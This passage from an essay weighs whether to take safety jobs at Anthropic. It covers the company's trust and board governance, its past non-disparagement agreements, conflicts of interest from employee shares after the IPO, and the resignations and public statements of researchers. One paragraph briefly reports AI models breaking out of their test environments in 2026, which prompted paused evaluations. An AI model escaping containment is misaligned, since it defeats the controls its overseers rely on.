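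The critic also accuses Anthropic of weakening laws that it claimed to want. Anthropic opposed a provision in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, that would have let the state sue companies over poor safety practices before any disaster was imminent. A company spokesperson replied that an early version of the bill might harm America's competitive position and that Anthropic wanted the bill to focus on frontier safety. The critic concedes that other AI companies behaved worse.

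Anthropic has since published more about who controls it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The company also has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity.

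The critic had suspected that the trust might be unable to remove the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust has no direct power to do so and can act only through the directors it chooses. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. He also thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the board's safety and risk committee are the head of a drug company and a former White House official. Anthropic declined to comment for that article.

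Anthropic's defenders can point to some evidence of restraint. After AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, both companies paused some evaluations to add safeguards, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). Anthropic also said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities.

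The changes to written policies are the strongest evidence in this dispute, because anyone can compare the versions. They show that a promise of future restraint is weak support for taking a job at Anthropic, though not that every job there is harmful. A researcher whose work would be useful only if Anthropic paused at a critical moment should discount that benefit heavily. The discount matters much less for findings the researcher can publish, since other people can use them whatever Anthropic does. Carlsmith himself thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

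### Colleagues and limits on speech

Some of the experts who advised 80,000 Hours warned that a person who judges a job correctly before taking it may judge it less well afterwards. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, since the leading companies show at least some concern about the risks. It suggests that employees keep friends outside the company, so that they also talk to people whose income doesn't depend on its success.

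It is difficult for people to tell whether an argument or a friendship has changed their minds. Carlsmith had an advantage because he had published his views before joining Anthropic, so he and others can check whether they change. He also plans to keep talking to people who disagree with the company. But he did not promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues' views, because his colleagues may have good arguments.

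Carlsmith also settled what he would be allowed to say. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the company's communications staff informed. He expects informal pressure, confidential information and lack of time to limit what he writes anyway, and he would consider it a strong reason to leave if they limited it too much. A less well-known applicant might not get the same terms, but can ask for them before signing.

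A company can restrict what employees say even after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. The agreements also barred them from mentioning that they had signed. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry, so the silence of people who left before then is poor evidence that they had no complaints.

Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements, and addressed them publicly only in July 2024, after a critic revealed them. A co-founder then said that the terms conflicted with the company's mission, and that it was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns. He also said that some earlier agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention having signed them. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, said that his explicitly barred him from mentioning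 it, and that the company had since released him from it. An applicant should therefore ask to see the standard leaving agreement as well as the employment contract.

### The dispute over shares

AI companies usually pay their employees partly in shares, which gives employees a reason to want the company to succeed commercially. Suppose an employee with $4 million in shares has to decide whether to report a fault that would delay a new model. If the delay would reduce the share price by 15%, reporting the fault could cost the employee $600,000.

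When Carlsmith announced his move, a critic asked why he felt comfortable accepting shares. The critic thought anyone who judges the safety of a company's models should, as a basic precaution, make sure they won't lose a fortune if they find a problem. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, especially for a decision as costly as leaving the race. But he did not want to turn down so much money casually, because he could donate it, fund his own projects, help his family, or use it to stay free to choose other work. He decided to accept the shares for now, keep thinking about it, and give them up later if that seemed right.

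Carlsmith was also unsure what general rule would be best. A company could pay all its staff in cash, or only its safety staff, at the same total value. If it did neither, a rule that safety staff should refuse shares would amount to a large pay cut for working on safety, and some strong researchers who care about both safety and money would choose capabilities work instead. This is a good argument against pressuring individuals to refuse shares, but it doesn't apply to a company paying safety staff in cash, since that needn't cut anybody's pay.

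An Anthropic employee who owns shares said in the discussion that the shares hardly affected their decisions, and that they could not recall ever thinking about their own wealth when arguing for something that would cost the company money. Someone replied that people are often unaware of what influences them. The employee accepted this, but thought that friends, status and the pleasure of being well informed were much stronger sources of bias. That may be true, but a company can remove a financial conflict far more easily than a social one.

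Others discussed how owning shares affects an employee's credibility. Inside the company, a warning may be more persuasive if the person giving it would also lose money. Outsiders can't easily tell what is in the company's interest, and many already suspect that talk of extinction is advertising, so they are more likely to believe someone who owns no shares.

Giving the money away reduces the conflict of interest less than one might expect. One employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, and said that Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar that its early employees donate, up to half of their shares. For later employees, it matches donations one for one, up to a quarter of their shares. If an early employee's donated shares lose a dollar in value, the charities could lose four dollars. Someone who cares about those charities still has a strong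 reason to want a high share price.

#### What the stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. After that, most employees must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must wait 60 days between making a plan and the first sale. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* shows that the restrictions on existing shareholders end in stages, some of them after the company's results for the second quarter of its 2027 financial year.

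The listing lets employees reduce the conflict, but only slowly. Someone who owned $4 million in shares and sold as early as possible at a constant price would still have 55%, or $2.2 million, after the first results. A 15% fall would then cost them $330,000 instead of $600,000. If they learned of a serious danger the next day, they couldn't quickly sell the rest. This restriction protects outside investors from insider trading, but it would leave the employee with a large financial interest in the decision about what to do. Employees should therefore set up a plan before any such decision arises.

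A wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees told Business Insider that the rules could make it easier for executives to share sensitive information with staff. This could help safety, since employees can't object to what they don't know about. The listing also creates a public share price that reacts to every delay, so employees can immediately see how much money the company's caution costs them.

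Anthropic's IPO may also make leaving easier. 80,000 Hours warns of "golden handcuffs", pay that rewards people for staying and leads some to leave later than they think they should. Once employees can sell their shares, the money depends less on staying. In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo expected the listing to make many of them millionaires. If many safety researchers leave, that alone won't show that they have lost faith in Anthropic, because some may no longer need a job.

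### People who left and people who stayed

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he had joined Anthropic earlier that year, partly because of its reputation for safety.

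Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully understood the stakes. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to stay in the race because a less careful company would otherwise win it. NDTV Profit's *'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026) reports that he called this a "hubristic gamble" that one company should not take on everyone's behalf. He asked researchers who remained whether "it's happening anyway" was a good enough reason to keep quiet. He acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race.

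Two Anthropic employees who stayed publicly agreed with much of this. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company. He puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

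The earlier departures from OpenAI had a more specific cause. In spring 2024 several senior members of its "superalignment" team left, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly did not provide it. This example is more useful to an applicant than a general warning because it identifies a promise that a company failed to keep and a resource that a safety team needs.

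Coxon left a job building more capable models, while Hubinger and Marks lead safety teams, so his case doesn't show that everyone who takes the risk seriously has to leave. If the role matters as much as 80,000 Hours thinks, all three could be acting correctly on nearly the same view of the danger. Their choices can't confirm that the role matters this much, because people who stay stand to lose colleagues, status and usually shares if they leave, and people who leave quietly rarely explain why.

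The case provides some evidence that insiders can get the public's attention. According to The Times of Israel, Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited the concerns when he said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Coxon had been at Anthropic for less than a year and revealed no secret test result. So the critic who thinks that only senior staff can give a useful warning was too pessimistic about how much attention other staff can get, though that attention may not lead to any law. The statements by Hubinger and Marks also show that at least some of Anthropic's senior researchers feel able to say alarming things in public while they still work there, though junior staff may not.

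### Facts that should change the decision

Many arguments about these jobs concern questions no applicant can settle, such as whether the world would be safer without Anthropic. An applicant can answer other questions in a few weeks by talking to the hiring manager, current team members and at least two people who have left the team.

| What to find out | A reason to say yes | A reason to say no |
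|---|---|---|
| What has the team's work changed? | It delayed a release, or outsiders now use its findings | It mostly made the next product better |
| Would the work still help if the company broke its promises? | Yes, because the team publishes it or it prevents theft | No, it helps only if the company later agrees to pause |
| Who would do the job otherwise? | Nobody for many months, or someone much less careful | Someone equally good, while a government institute needs the applicant |
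| Can managers move the applicant to other work? | Only with the applicant's agreement, in writing | Yes, or they suggested a capabilities role during the interviews |
| What may the applicant say, both during the job and afterwards? | Anything about AI risk that isn't confidential | Nothing critical after leaving |
| Can the applicant afford to quit? | Yes, even if the shares become worthless | No, a mortgage or a family depends on the next payment of shares |

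The second question probably matters most for a safety role, given how often companies have changed their policies. For a security role, the first and third matter more. The fourth question also comes up in practice, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other work to people who applied for safety roles.

The default answer to capabilities and commercial roles should be no. Doing these jobs well speeds up AI development, so the speedup is much harder to call a side effect than it is in a safety role, and the ratio of benefit to harm would have to be far higher. To justify an exception, the applicant would need strong evidence from people outside the company that it is more careful than the one it would overtake. Learning useful skills is a weaker reason to take one of these jobs than it used to be, because more independent groups can now teach them.

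Someone who accepts the job should treat the decision as temporary and set stopping rules before the first day. A safety researcher might decide to leave if the company withholds computing power it promised the team, blocks publication of an alarming result, or releases a model over the team's written objection.
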